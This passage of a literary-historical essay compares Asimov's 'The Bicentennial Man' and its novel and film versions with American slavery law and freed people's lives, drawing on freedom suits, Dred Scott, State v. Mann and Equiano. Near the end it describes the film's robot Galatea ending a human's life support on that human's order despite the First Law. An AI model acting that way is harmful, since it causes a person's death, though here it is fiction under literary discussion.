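In Missouri, a slave whose owner would not agree to a sale could sometimes bring a freedom suit. The plaintiff claimed to be legally free already but still held as a slave, as PBS's *This new memorial honors the hundreds of enslaved Missourians* explains. A territorial statute of 1807 gave slaves the right to sue, and Missouri reinforced it in 1824, according to the National Park Service's *Freedom Suits*. St. Louis courts heard 287 of these suits between 1810 and 1860, and 110 succeeded, by the count in the National Park Service's *Slavery and the Law*.

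Dred Scott was the most famous plaintiff. His owner, an army surgeon named John Emerson, had taken him to Illinois and then to Fort Snelling, in what is now Minnesota, although slavery was illegal in both places. Scott and his wife, Harriet, filed separate petitions in 1846, relying on the Missouri doctrine of "once free, always free". The National Park Service's *Dred Scott* lists several possible reasons for their timing, including that Emerson's widow had refused their offer to buy their freedom.

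The Scotts lost their first trial and won their second in 1850, but the Missouri Supreme Court reversed that verdict two years later, reasoning that times had changed. Scott then sued in the federal courts and lost in the US Supreme Court in 1857. Chief Justice Roger Taney held that Black Americans, whether free or enslaved, could not be citizens of the United States, so Scott could not sue in federal court. He wrote that they had "no rights which the white man was bound to respect". By then Emerson's widow had married a congressman who opposed slavery. The Scotts passed to the Blow family, which had owned Scott before Emerson did, and the Blows chose to free them that May, eleven years after the Scotts first sued.

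Scott's opponents wanted to keep him as property, but Sir had already agreed to let Andrew go, and only outsiders objected. Scott claimed a freedom that existing law had given him, whereas Andrew asked the judge to make new law. Nobody in Andrew's case said that a robot had no right to come to court. Still, the regional attorney reasoned much as Taney did. Each argued that the claimant belonged to a class that could not have the right in question, so his individual qualities could not help him.

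North Carolina's judges gave even more weight to the owner's wishes. In *Bryan v. Wadsworth* (1835), they rejected a man's claim to freedom because his owner had never agreed to give up her power over him. They cited an earlier decision that even the legislature could not free a slave without the master's consent. Andrew's judge took the opposite view, at least in his wording. If nobody may deny freedom to a mind like Andrew's, then Sir couldn't have denied it either, and Andrew didn't need to offer him money.

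The reasoning in a Massachusetts case of 1783 is closer to the judge's. Pargas (2025), in *The Spectrum of Black Freedom in the Age of Slavery*, describes how Chief Justice William Cushing confirmed the freedom of a man named Quock Walker on the basis of the state constitution, which declared all men free and equal. Cushing also wrote of an "innate desire of Liberty" that Heaven had given all human beings, whatever their colour or "shape of noses", and denied that there could be "perpetual servitude of a rational creature".

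Andrew's judge asked for two things close to reason and a desire for liberty. But Cushing attributed that desire to every human being, so his argument condemned all slavery. The census of 1790 recorded no slaves in Massachusetts. Andrew's judge protected only minds that met his conditions, and no other robot ever came forward. Blum remarks that the judge's statement would have overthrown the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, which let owners recover people who had escaped. It would have, because people who fled slavery plainly understood freedom and wanted it.

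### A judge on the master's power

Few American judges described a master's power as bluntly as Thomas Ruffin of the North Carolina Supreme Court did in *State v. Mann* (1829). According to Murray's *State v. Mann*, John Mann had hired an enslaved woman named Lydia from her owner. He whipped her for a trifling offence, and when she tried to escape, he shot and gravely wounded her. A jury convicted him of assault and battery, and he appealed.

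Ruffin held that anyone who hired a slave had an owner's authority during the hire, so he had to decide whether an owner could commit a crime by beating his own slave. The lawyers had compared masters with parents and tutors, who may use only moderate force. Ruffin replied that a parent or tutor disciplines a child for the child's good, while a master keeps a slave for profit. He argued that no one could convince a slave that he had a moral duty to work for another person's benefit. Such work could come only from someone with "no will of his own", and only uncontrolled authority over a slave's body could produce that obedience. The master's power therefore "must be absolute to render the submission of the slave perfect". The court overturned Mann's conviction.

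Abolitionists used Ruffin's opinion more than southerners did, according to Legal History Blog's *Greene on New Evidence on Old Case* (2009). Harriet Beecher Stowe, who wrote *Uncle Tom's Cabin*, admired its clarity but called it "so dreadful in its results". Ruffin said he felt the harshness of his rule and that everyone must privately reject it as a moral principle. Scholars have become less willing to admire him because he held pro-slavery views and took an active part in the slave trade, according to the Advisory Commission on Portraits' *Report and Recommendation to the Supreme Court of North Carolina* (2020).

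U.S. Robots builds into its robots the obedience that Judge Thomas Ruffin, in State v. Mann (1829), thought only force could produce in a slave. Lydia, the enslaved woman in that case, had a will of her own, and John Mann shot her when she ran from him. The men on the road who tell Andrew to lie still don't need a gun, because the Second Law compels him to obey.

This explains why emancipation does less for Andrew than it would have done for Lydia. If Ruffin was right, a slave submits because the master has unlimited power to hurt her, so a law that removed this power would also remove her reason to submit. Andrew submits because of the Second Law, which the court left in place.

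Ruffin also argued that slaves were safer than his rule suggested, partly because owners had a financial interest in looking after them. North Carolina's courts already allowed a stranger to be prosecuted for beating someone else's slave. Andrew had similar protection while he belonged to Sir, but he lost it when the court declared him free.

### Papers and guardians

The free Black population of the United States grew from about 60,000 in 1790 to more than 488,000 in 1860. Pargas shows that their rights varied greatly from state to state. In Massachusetts, Black men could vote and Black people could testify in court, while in Virginia freedom was a privilege the state could take back.

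From 1793, free Black Virginians had to carry a copy of their registration at all times. An 1806 law gave newly freed people twelve months to leave the state. Most stayed illegally, and the authorities could enslave them again for it. Between 1823 and 1827, Accomack County alone sentenced forty-four free people to enslavement and transportation for crimes such as larceny and arson. In Richmond, officials arrested ninety-seven free people as suspected runaways between 1841 and 1846 and released them once they proved they were free. When no owner claimed a prisoner, officials usually auctioned the person to cover jail costs, and many of these unclaimed prisoners were probably free.

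Other states had similar rules. Walker's *The Legal Status of Free Blacks in Early Kentucky, 1792-1825* explains that Kentuckians presumed anyone of African descent was a slave, so a traveller without free papers could be imprisoned as a runaway. Even Ohio, where slavery was illegal, required Black migrants to register on arrival under its laws of 1804, according to the House Divided Project. From 1807 it also demanded a $500 bond for their good behaviour. But Ohio did try to deter kidnappers with a $1,000 fine for anyone who unlawfully carried a free Black person out of the state, according to Milestone Documents' *Ohio Black Code*.

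Virginia went furthest in 1856, when it allowed free Black adults to petition a court to be enslaved by a master of their choice. West, in *Nominal Slavery, Free People of Colour and Enslavement Requests*, warns that the usual term, "voluntary slavery", is contentious. Someone who faced expulsion from the state and separation from a wife or children had little choice.

Andrew never has to carry papers, register or leave home. The story's closest match to such rules is the part of the court order that kept Sir responsible for him. Georgia had a more elaborate version. Under the *Act Concerning Free Persons of Color and Their Guardians* (1833), guardians had to report each year on the free people in their charge, including how those people had obtained their freedom. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reports that an 1834 Savannah ordinance made free people register annually and name a white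 guardian who was responsible for them. Cerato's (2014) study of Savannah found that free people could not use their legal rights without these guardians.

Sir's responsibility was much lighter than this. Asimov attaches no duties to it, and Andrew threatened a lawsuit in his own name long after Sir died. But both arrangements require someone else to answer for a free person. Andrew also relied on the Martins and their law firm whenever he needed anything from a court or a company, much as a free man in Savannah relied on his guardian.

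### Equiano in Savannah

Equiano sailed to Savannah in August 1766, within weeks of buying his freedom. A merchant's slave insulted and struck him there, and Equiano beat the man. The merchant demanded that the captain hand Equiano over for a flogging around the town. Equiano knew there was "little or no law" for a free Black man in Savannah, so he hid for five days until the captain had persuaded the merchant to drop the demand.

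He came back the next year and spent an evening at the house of Mosa, a Black friend. A patrol arrested Equiano because there was a light in the house after nine o'clock, but left Mosa alone. Equiano explains that Mosa was still a slave and "had his master to protect him". The patrol held Equiano overnight, threatened to flog him, and let him go only after he sent for a white doctor who knew him.

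Andrew's attackers drew the same distinction when they asked who would object, since he was nobody's property. In both cases, an owner would have had a reason to complain, but a free man or robot had to hope that a friend would come to help.

During the same stay in Savannah, two white men stopped Equiano outside the town. One said that Equiano was the man the other had lost, and the other swore that he was. Equiano told them to keep off, because he had seen people play this trick on other free Black men. One remarked that he spoke English too well. Equiano replied that he was also carrying a stick and was ready to use it. They talked a little longer and left.

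The kidnappers had to pretend that Equiano already belonged to one of them, because the law did not let them take a free man. The men who met Andrew knew he was free and did not pretend otherwise. They thought that if he belonged to nobody, he could belong to them. Papers would not have helped Andrew, since the men didn't doubt his status. He also could not refuse and threaten to fight, as Equiano did.

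Equiano was lucky as well as brave. In 1822 a man named Reddin Herring seized Phillis, a free woman from Philadelphia, in St. Louis and sold her into slavery in Louisiana. She sued for her freedom fourteen years later. The court declared her free and ordered Herring to pay her $5,000 in lost wages, but it later dismissed the case because she missed a court date.

### After 1865

The Civil War ended in 1865, and that December the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery throughout the United States, except as a punishment for crime. Southern legislatures had already begun in November to pass the Black Codes, laws that restricted freed people. Mississippi required them to have written proof of a home or a job every January. Workers who quit before their contracts ended lost their wages for the year, and sheriffs could hire out anyone who could not pay a fine for vagrancy. Historians have usually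 traced the codes to the older laws on free Black people, although the Union Army's labour rules for escaped slaves may have been another model.

Nobody in the story passes a law like the Black Codes against Andrew. Planters wanted the Codes because the South depended on the labour of freed people, who could now stop working for them. Andrew is one robot among millions, and the rest still obey orders. Anyone who wanted his labour could order him to work, and he would need somebody like George to send them away.

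### Where the comparison fails

The Second Law makes Andrew obey human orders, and he cannot evade it or remove it by campaigning. No freed person was bound in this way. Statutes, patrols and the threat of violence restricted free Black people, but they could evade or resist all of these. Most freed Virginians ignored the order to leave the state, and campaigners got Massachusetts to repeal its ban on interracial marriage in 1843.

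Slaveholders also had to suppress a desire for freedom that already existed. Missouri's patrols could give ten lashes to a slave who was out without a pass, and in 1847 the state forbade all Black residents to learn to read and write. These laws would have been unnecessary if slaves had been content. U.S. Robots instead tried to build robots that would never want to be free and, as far as anyone in the story knows, it succeeded.

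Andrew is also more isolated than free Black people were. They had families, churches and political movements, and many of them worked to free people who were still enslaved. Andrew helps with a campaign to protect all robots from harm, but he never asks a court to free another robot.

The most serious difference from Andrew's case is that enslaved people were always human. Their owners denied an obvious fact, whereas people who met Andrew had some reason to wonder whether a machine could feel or want anything. A reader who takes the comparison too literally might conclude that the humanity of enslaved people was also in question until they proved it by showing enough talent.

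### The critics' dispute

Anderson thinks the story is clearly meant to remind Americans that groups such as African Americans had to fight for their freedom and for acceptance. She compares the attack on the road with the indignities they suffered. She also stresses that Asimov wrote the story for a volume commemorating the national bicentennial, but this is weak evidence because he looked for a different bicentennial precisely to avoid the national one. Her better evidence is a line in the story about times when "segments of the human population fought for full human rights", though it names no particular group.

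In Dynamic Subspace's *Bicentennial Man*, Jason Ellis argues that Asimov closely follows the pattern of slave narratives by Equiano, Frederick Douglass and Booker T. Washington. Andrew becomes aware of his condition, tries to buy his freedom with money he has earned, sees a different way of life on the Moon, and spends his life proving himself the equal of others. Ellis also links the attackers' remark about taking a robot nobody owns to the fear of re-enslavement among freed people who travelled with manumission papers. He concedes that Andrew's successes oversimplify what people of colour have had to go through.

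Ellis adds that slave narratives refuted Thomas Jefferson's claim that enslaved people were dull in imagination, and that Andrew's carving similarly refutes low expectations of robots. The parallel is imperfect because Jefferson made a claim about a whole people, so a single good book by one of them counted against it. Andrew's carving shows only what one unusual robot could do, and his makers attribute it to an accident in his brain.

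In an earlier post, *Isaac Asimov's "The Bicentennial Man" and Chris Columbus' Bicentennial Man* (Dynamic Subspace, 2009), Ellis says that he had long known Asimov's robots to be an allegory for African Americans. He noticed the likeness to slave narratives when he reread the story just after a course on African-American literature. Reading it so soon after the course may have made the likeness look closer than it is, though he could still be right.

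The Middle Spaces' *“I AM A MAN!” Machine Man, Robot Desire and Racial Assimilation* (2013) accepts most of the parallels but concludes that the story fails as a metaphor for slavery. It points out that Andrew is a butler, and that the Martins discuss him in his presence as white southerners talked in front of Black servants. But he wins his freedom quickly and easily, with no *Dred Scott* decision to stop him, and the manufacturer designs all the other robots never to want what he wants. The essay argues that American slavery was meant to remove even the idea of freedom from enslaved people but never entirely succeeded. It also objects that Asimov leaves out the history of slavery and civil rights and is sentimental about service, since Andrew dies thinking of his owner's daughter.

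The charge about history is slightly overstated, given the line that Anderson found, but one vague sentence is weak evidence against it. The rest of the criticism is convincing, since a story can borrow the outline of a slave narrative and still be a poor guide to slavery. This criticism applies more to Anderson's reading than to Ellis's.

Blum also reads Asimov's robots as an allegory of slavery, but he doubts that the story works as a history of Black Americans. He asks whether the ending would mean that they are "free at last, but dead" if Andrew's two hundred years stood for their history. He thinks the story is about what separates any slave from humanity, whatever the period.

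Liptak doubts that Asimov drew on American slavery. He says the robots never felt to him as though they came from that history, and that they exist as workers and servants in an idyllic version of post-war America. Liptak is describing an impression, however, and Asimov certainly had slavery in general in mind. Andrew asks the judge whether he would wish to be a slave, and Blum notes that a character in "Runaround" says engineers gave the early robots "healthy slave complexes".

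It is harder to show that Asimov drew on American slavery in particular. People also bought their freedom in ancient Rome, and he could have invented the scene on the road without reading about kidnappers in Georgia. Even the purchase, which looks most like a borrowing from history, may have come from the story idea that Judy-Lynn del Rey suggested to him.

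## How the novel and the film changed the story

The 1992 novel, published under the names of Asimov and Robert Silverberg, stays close to Asimov's story. For the 1999 film *Bicentennial Man*, screenwriter Nicholas Kazan and director Chris Columbus changed how Andrew becomes free and what happens to him afterwards. Jason Ellis compared Andrew's life with slave narratives in an essay about the film for Dynamic Subspace. He thinks Asimov's story makes its point about equality much more confidently than the film does.

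### The novel

*The Positronic Man*, by Asimov and Silverberg, begins with Andrew's visit to the robot surgeon, as the story does, but gives him much more to say about obedience. In the story he says only that he can make the surgeon stand up or sit down. In the novel he tells it that it must take orders from any human being, even "a child, a fool, a boor, a rogue", and that he could make it take itself apart limb by limb. Readers therefore know how much the Second Law demands before they reach the court case. Andrew then tells the surgeon that he is a robot too, but he doesn't add that anyone could give him the same orders.

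The surgeon replies that it would gladly do things Andrew considers degrading, but that "they would not seem idiotic or trivial or degrading to me". Andrew has his own idea of how people should treat him, so an order to stand on his head would be much worse for him than for a robot without pride.

When the surgeon refuses to harm him, Andrew asks whether this is the robot version of the Hippocratic Oath. The surgeon says that the oath is a voluntary pledge, whereas its own rule is built into its circuitry. This is a better answer than Sir gave when Andrew compared the Three Laws with human laws.

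The novel also gives a different reason for the surgeon having its own brain. In the story, the surgeon needs one for its work. In the novel, remote-controlled sensors and tools would be enough, and the surgeon has a brain partly because patients like to think that an individual is operating on them.

The novel, *The Positronic Man*, keeps the court case. According to TV Tropes, the judge and the opposing attorney, unnamed in the story, become Harold Kramer and James Van Buren. Ellis calls the two plots nearly identical and considers the novel's additions largely insignificant. He lists them as description, extra dialogue, and longer passages on the history of robots and Andrew's trip to the Moon. Kirkus Reviews also found no significant improvement on the original. If Ellis's list is complete, the ruling frees Andrew on the same terms as in the story, and the attack on the road still follows.

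The novel's added history suggests why people might have opposed Andrew's freedom, which Asimov never explained in 1976. By 2007, governments had banned nearly all robots from Earth because people feared for their jobs. The population then fell, and workers became so scarce that people needed robots to sweep streets and drive taxis, but many tolerated them only under tight restrictions. By the time of the hearing, opponents probably had less reason to worry about their wages than about a robot without an owner to control it.

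### Sir's gift

The film's Andrew arrives in 2005 at the home of Richard Martin, a clockmaker, and earns a fortune making clocks. He learns from history books how much people value freedom. *Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence* (Kır, Ünügür and Yılmaz, 2025) quotes him telling Sir, "I want to have what so many have died for." He offers Sir all the money he has made. Sir is as hurt as in the story, but he doesn't go to court. He frees Andrew on the spot and orders him out of the house: "You wanted freedom. You must accept the consequences."

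The film leaves out the court hearing, so Andrew's freedom is a private gift from Sir. In the story, the judge's ruling applied to Sir's heirs and the manufacturer as well as to Sir. In the film, Sir can give up only his own power over Andrew, as Robert King did when he freed Equiano. Sir has already learned that robots have no legal rights. Once he lets Andrew go, Andrew is an object that belongs to nobody, which is how the men on the road described him in the story. Sir's grandson Lloyd, who calls Andrew "it," might have tried to claim him as family property. No ruling prevents this, though nobody in the film tries it.

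The studios' publicity still included a court. In *Bicentennial Man Production Information*, which Touchstone Pictures and Columbia Pictures issued about two weeks before the film opened, the court finds that it cannot deny freedom to a being with "a mind advanced enough to desire freedom so passionately". The publicists may have worked from an earlier script or from Asimov's story. Unlike the ruling in the story, theirs does not require the mind to grasp what freedom is, and it adds passion, which a judge would find hard to measure in a robot.

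In the film, Andrew also leaves home when he is freed, while in the story he stays close to the family. According to the studios' notes, Andrew as property cannot decide where to live or come and go as he pleases. Yet Sir's first act after freeing him is to forbid him to live in the house. It isn't clear whether the Second Law makes Andrew go, since a human guest would also have to leave if the owner insisted.

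Ellis compares this scene with the eviction of African Americans from plantations after the Civil War, when they had nowhere to go. He concedes that Andrew overcomes the difficulty easily. Andrew is rich, and according to the *SF Encyclopedia*, he builds a tasteful bungalow on the family's beach. Years later, Sir apologises on his deathbed for sending him away. An apology is a suitable remedy if the worst effect of Andrew's emancipation was the end of a friendship, but it doesn't change his legal position.

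### Alone among strangers

In Columbus's film, Andrew spends about twenty years after Sir's death searching for another robot like himself, crossing deserts and snow-covered mountains. In Asimov's story, two strangers attack him on a walk to the town library. The film omits that scene, and nobody uses the Second Law against Andrew on his much longer journey.

The audience therefore never sees that a free robot must still obey anyone who speaks to it. A viewer could reasonably assume that Andrew stopped having to take orders when Sir let him go. Ellis objects to the omission for another reason. He thinks the attack shows readers a real threat to Andrew and explains why Andrew keeps trying to become human. Without it, he says, Andrew never faces danger along the way, and his victories don't look hard-won. In an earlier Dynamic Subspace post, Ellis complained that the film erased the anxiety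 and hardship of the original.

The attack also led George to campaign for a law to protect all robots. The film has nothing similar, because the courts appear only in its last twelve minutes, according to TV Tropes, and deal only with Andrew.

Some of the film's sense of safety comes from its setting. The *SF Encyclopedia* complains that only invited guests enter the Martins' enormous seaside estate and that the family defeats every would-be villain with money. When the head of NorthAm Robotics, the film's version of U.S. Robots, quotes Andrew an enormous price for a more expressive face, Andrew says he earns about that much in a month, and the executive admits that he makes less than that in a year. Andrew's wealth also helps him against the manufacturer in the story, but it doesn't protect him from the men who threaten him on the road.

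Ellis also blames Columbus's direction. The sets are bright and spotless, wide shots weaken the emotional scenes, and characters settle their conflicts almost as soon as they begin.

Inverse's *Robin Williams' Most Misunderstood Movie Challenges How We Think of Robots* defends the film as understated and tender. It argues that the film is clever to give Andrew a clumsy metal body that makes him hard to sympathise with during the first half, because a human-looking Andrew would have won viewers over too easily. This is a fair defence of the costume, which may help viewers understand why some characters dismiss Andrew as an appliance. But the costume doesn't show viewers what any passer-by could make him do.

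### Galatea

Andrew's search ends in San Francisco, where he meets Galatea, a robot of his model. She dances and chatters, but he soon realises that her charm comes from a personality chip. Her owner, Rupert Burns, whose father designed their model, later helps Andrew to look human.

Andrew adjusts Galatea's chip so that she will stand up for herself. She becomes surly, complains about saying "Yes, Rupert, sir" all day, and stops getting her work done. Burns begs Andrew to change her back, and Andrew lets him do it. Kowalczyk thinks even her rebellion is mechanical and superficial.

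In Nicholas Kazan's screenplay for the film, Andrew changes Galatea's desires without asking her, then lets her owner change them again for the owner's convenience. Kazan plays this as comedy, but it raises the question of what anyone could do for a contented servant. Andrew had asked Sir for freedom because he wanted it himself, but nobody finds out what Galatea would have wanted if she had had as many years to learn as he did.

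### Orders in the film

Ellis overlooks one cruel order, given long before Andrew is free. Miss, the elder daughter, tells him to jump out of an upstairs window. The Second Law makes him obey, and the fall damages him. This is worse than any order he receives in the story, where Miss only tells him to play.

Sir announces in response that although Andrew is "technically a piece of property", the family will treat him as a person. Sir is much like the kind master in Pettit's example. In the film, a spiteful child's use of the Second Law shows how dangerous it is, and a decent owner then solves the problem with a household rule, which would not protect Andrew from anyone outside the family.

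Later, Sir invites Andrew to look at the view from a thirty-seventh-floor window. Andrew's damaged eye twitches and he declines. TV Tropes counts this as disobeying a direct order. Under Asimov's rules, though, a casual invitation has little force, and the Third Law might outweigh it if Andrew thought the window was dangerous. Still, viewers see him refuse his owner without consequences, which makes the Second Law look much weaker than it is in the story.

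Robin Williams, who played Andrew, described the Three Laws as "a kind of moral directive" in the studios' notes. In the film, they do work more like a conscience than a mechanism. Andrew introduces the Laws to the family with a noisy light show that frightens the girls, and he promises not to repeat it. Kowalczyk observes that hardly anyone gives the Laws serious thought after that. People sometimes act against their conscience, so if the Laws are only a conscience, Andrew could become autonomous without anyone changing his brain.

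For the operation that makes Andrew mortal, Kazan also replaced the robot surgeon with Burns, a human who can refuse. The change makes Andrew more likeable, but it removes the scene in which he uses the Second Law just as his attackers did.

After Andrew dies, his partner Portia, now very old, tells Galatea to switch off the machine keeping Portia alive. Galatea hesitates until Portia says it is an order, the last in the film, and then obeys, though the First Law should have stopped her. Ellis calls this a gross violation, and the *SF Encyclopedia* notes that nobody in the film remarks on it.

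Kowalczyk sees the act as a rebellion in which Galatea, with tears in her eyes, knowingly breaks her programming. He connects her freedom to choose with Portia's freedom to die. But Galatea acts because a human has ordered her to, and she then repeats the phrase Andrew used as a servant, "One is glad to be of service." She still seems bound by the Second Law, even if she is free of the First.

### The wish to marry

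In the film, Portia is Little Miss's granddaughter, and Embeth Davidtz plays both women. Portia does not appear in Asimov's story or the novel. Gail Katz, one of the producers, praised Kazan for going beyond the story by creating a romance. Andrew falls in love with Portia and persuades her not to marry another man. She warns him that society will never accept them as a couple, and he asks the World Congress to declare him human so that they can marry.

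In the story, Andrew first asks for the right to life. In the film, he wants the state to recognise his existing relationship with Portia as a marriage. Legal recognition is the first thing he wants that he can't get from a friend or pay for himself. Sir could free him and Burns could rebuild him, but Portia's consent alone could not make their marriage legal.

The marriage plot is also Ellis's main reason for defending the film. The US Supreme Court had struck down bans on interracial marriage in *Loving v. Virginia* in 1967, nine years before Asimov published the story, but he did not take up the subject. The film appeared three years after the Defense of Marriage Act of 1996, which let states refuse to recognise same-sex marriages from other states. Ellis, who finished his essay in 2011, thought Andrew's campaign anticipated the growing demand for same-sex marriage and might prove prophetic.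 But he found it odd that a film about civil rights had an almost entirely white cast. Its only prominent Black characters are a jazz singer and the President who finally recognises Andrew.

Ellis is right that the film raises a civil rights question that the story does not. But couples barred from marrying could still decide for themselves whether they wanted to, whereas under Asimov's Laws Andrew could not refuse if Portia firmly ordered him to marry her. In the film he courts her and she resists, so there is little doubt about what he wants at first. But if she later told him to stay with her and he did, she could not be sure that he had chosen to.
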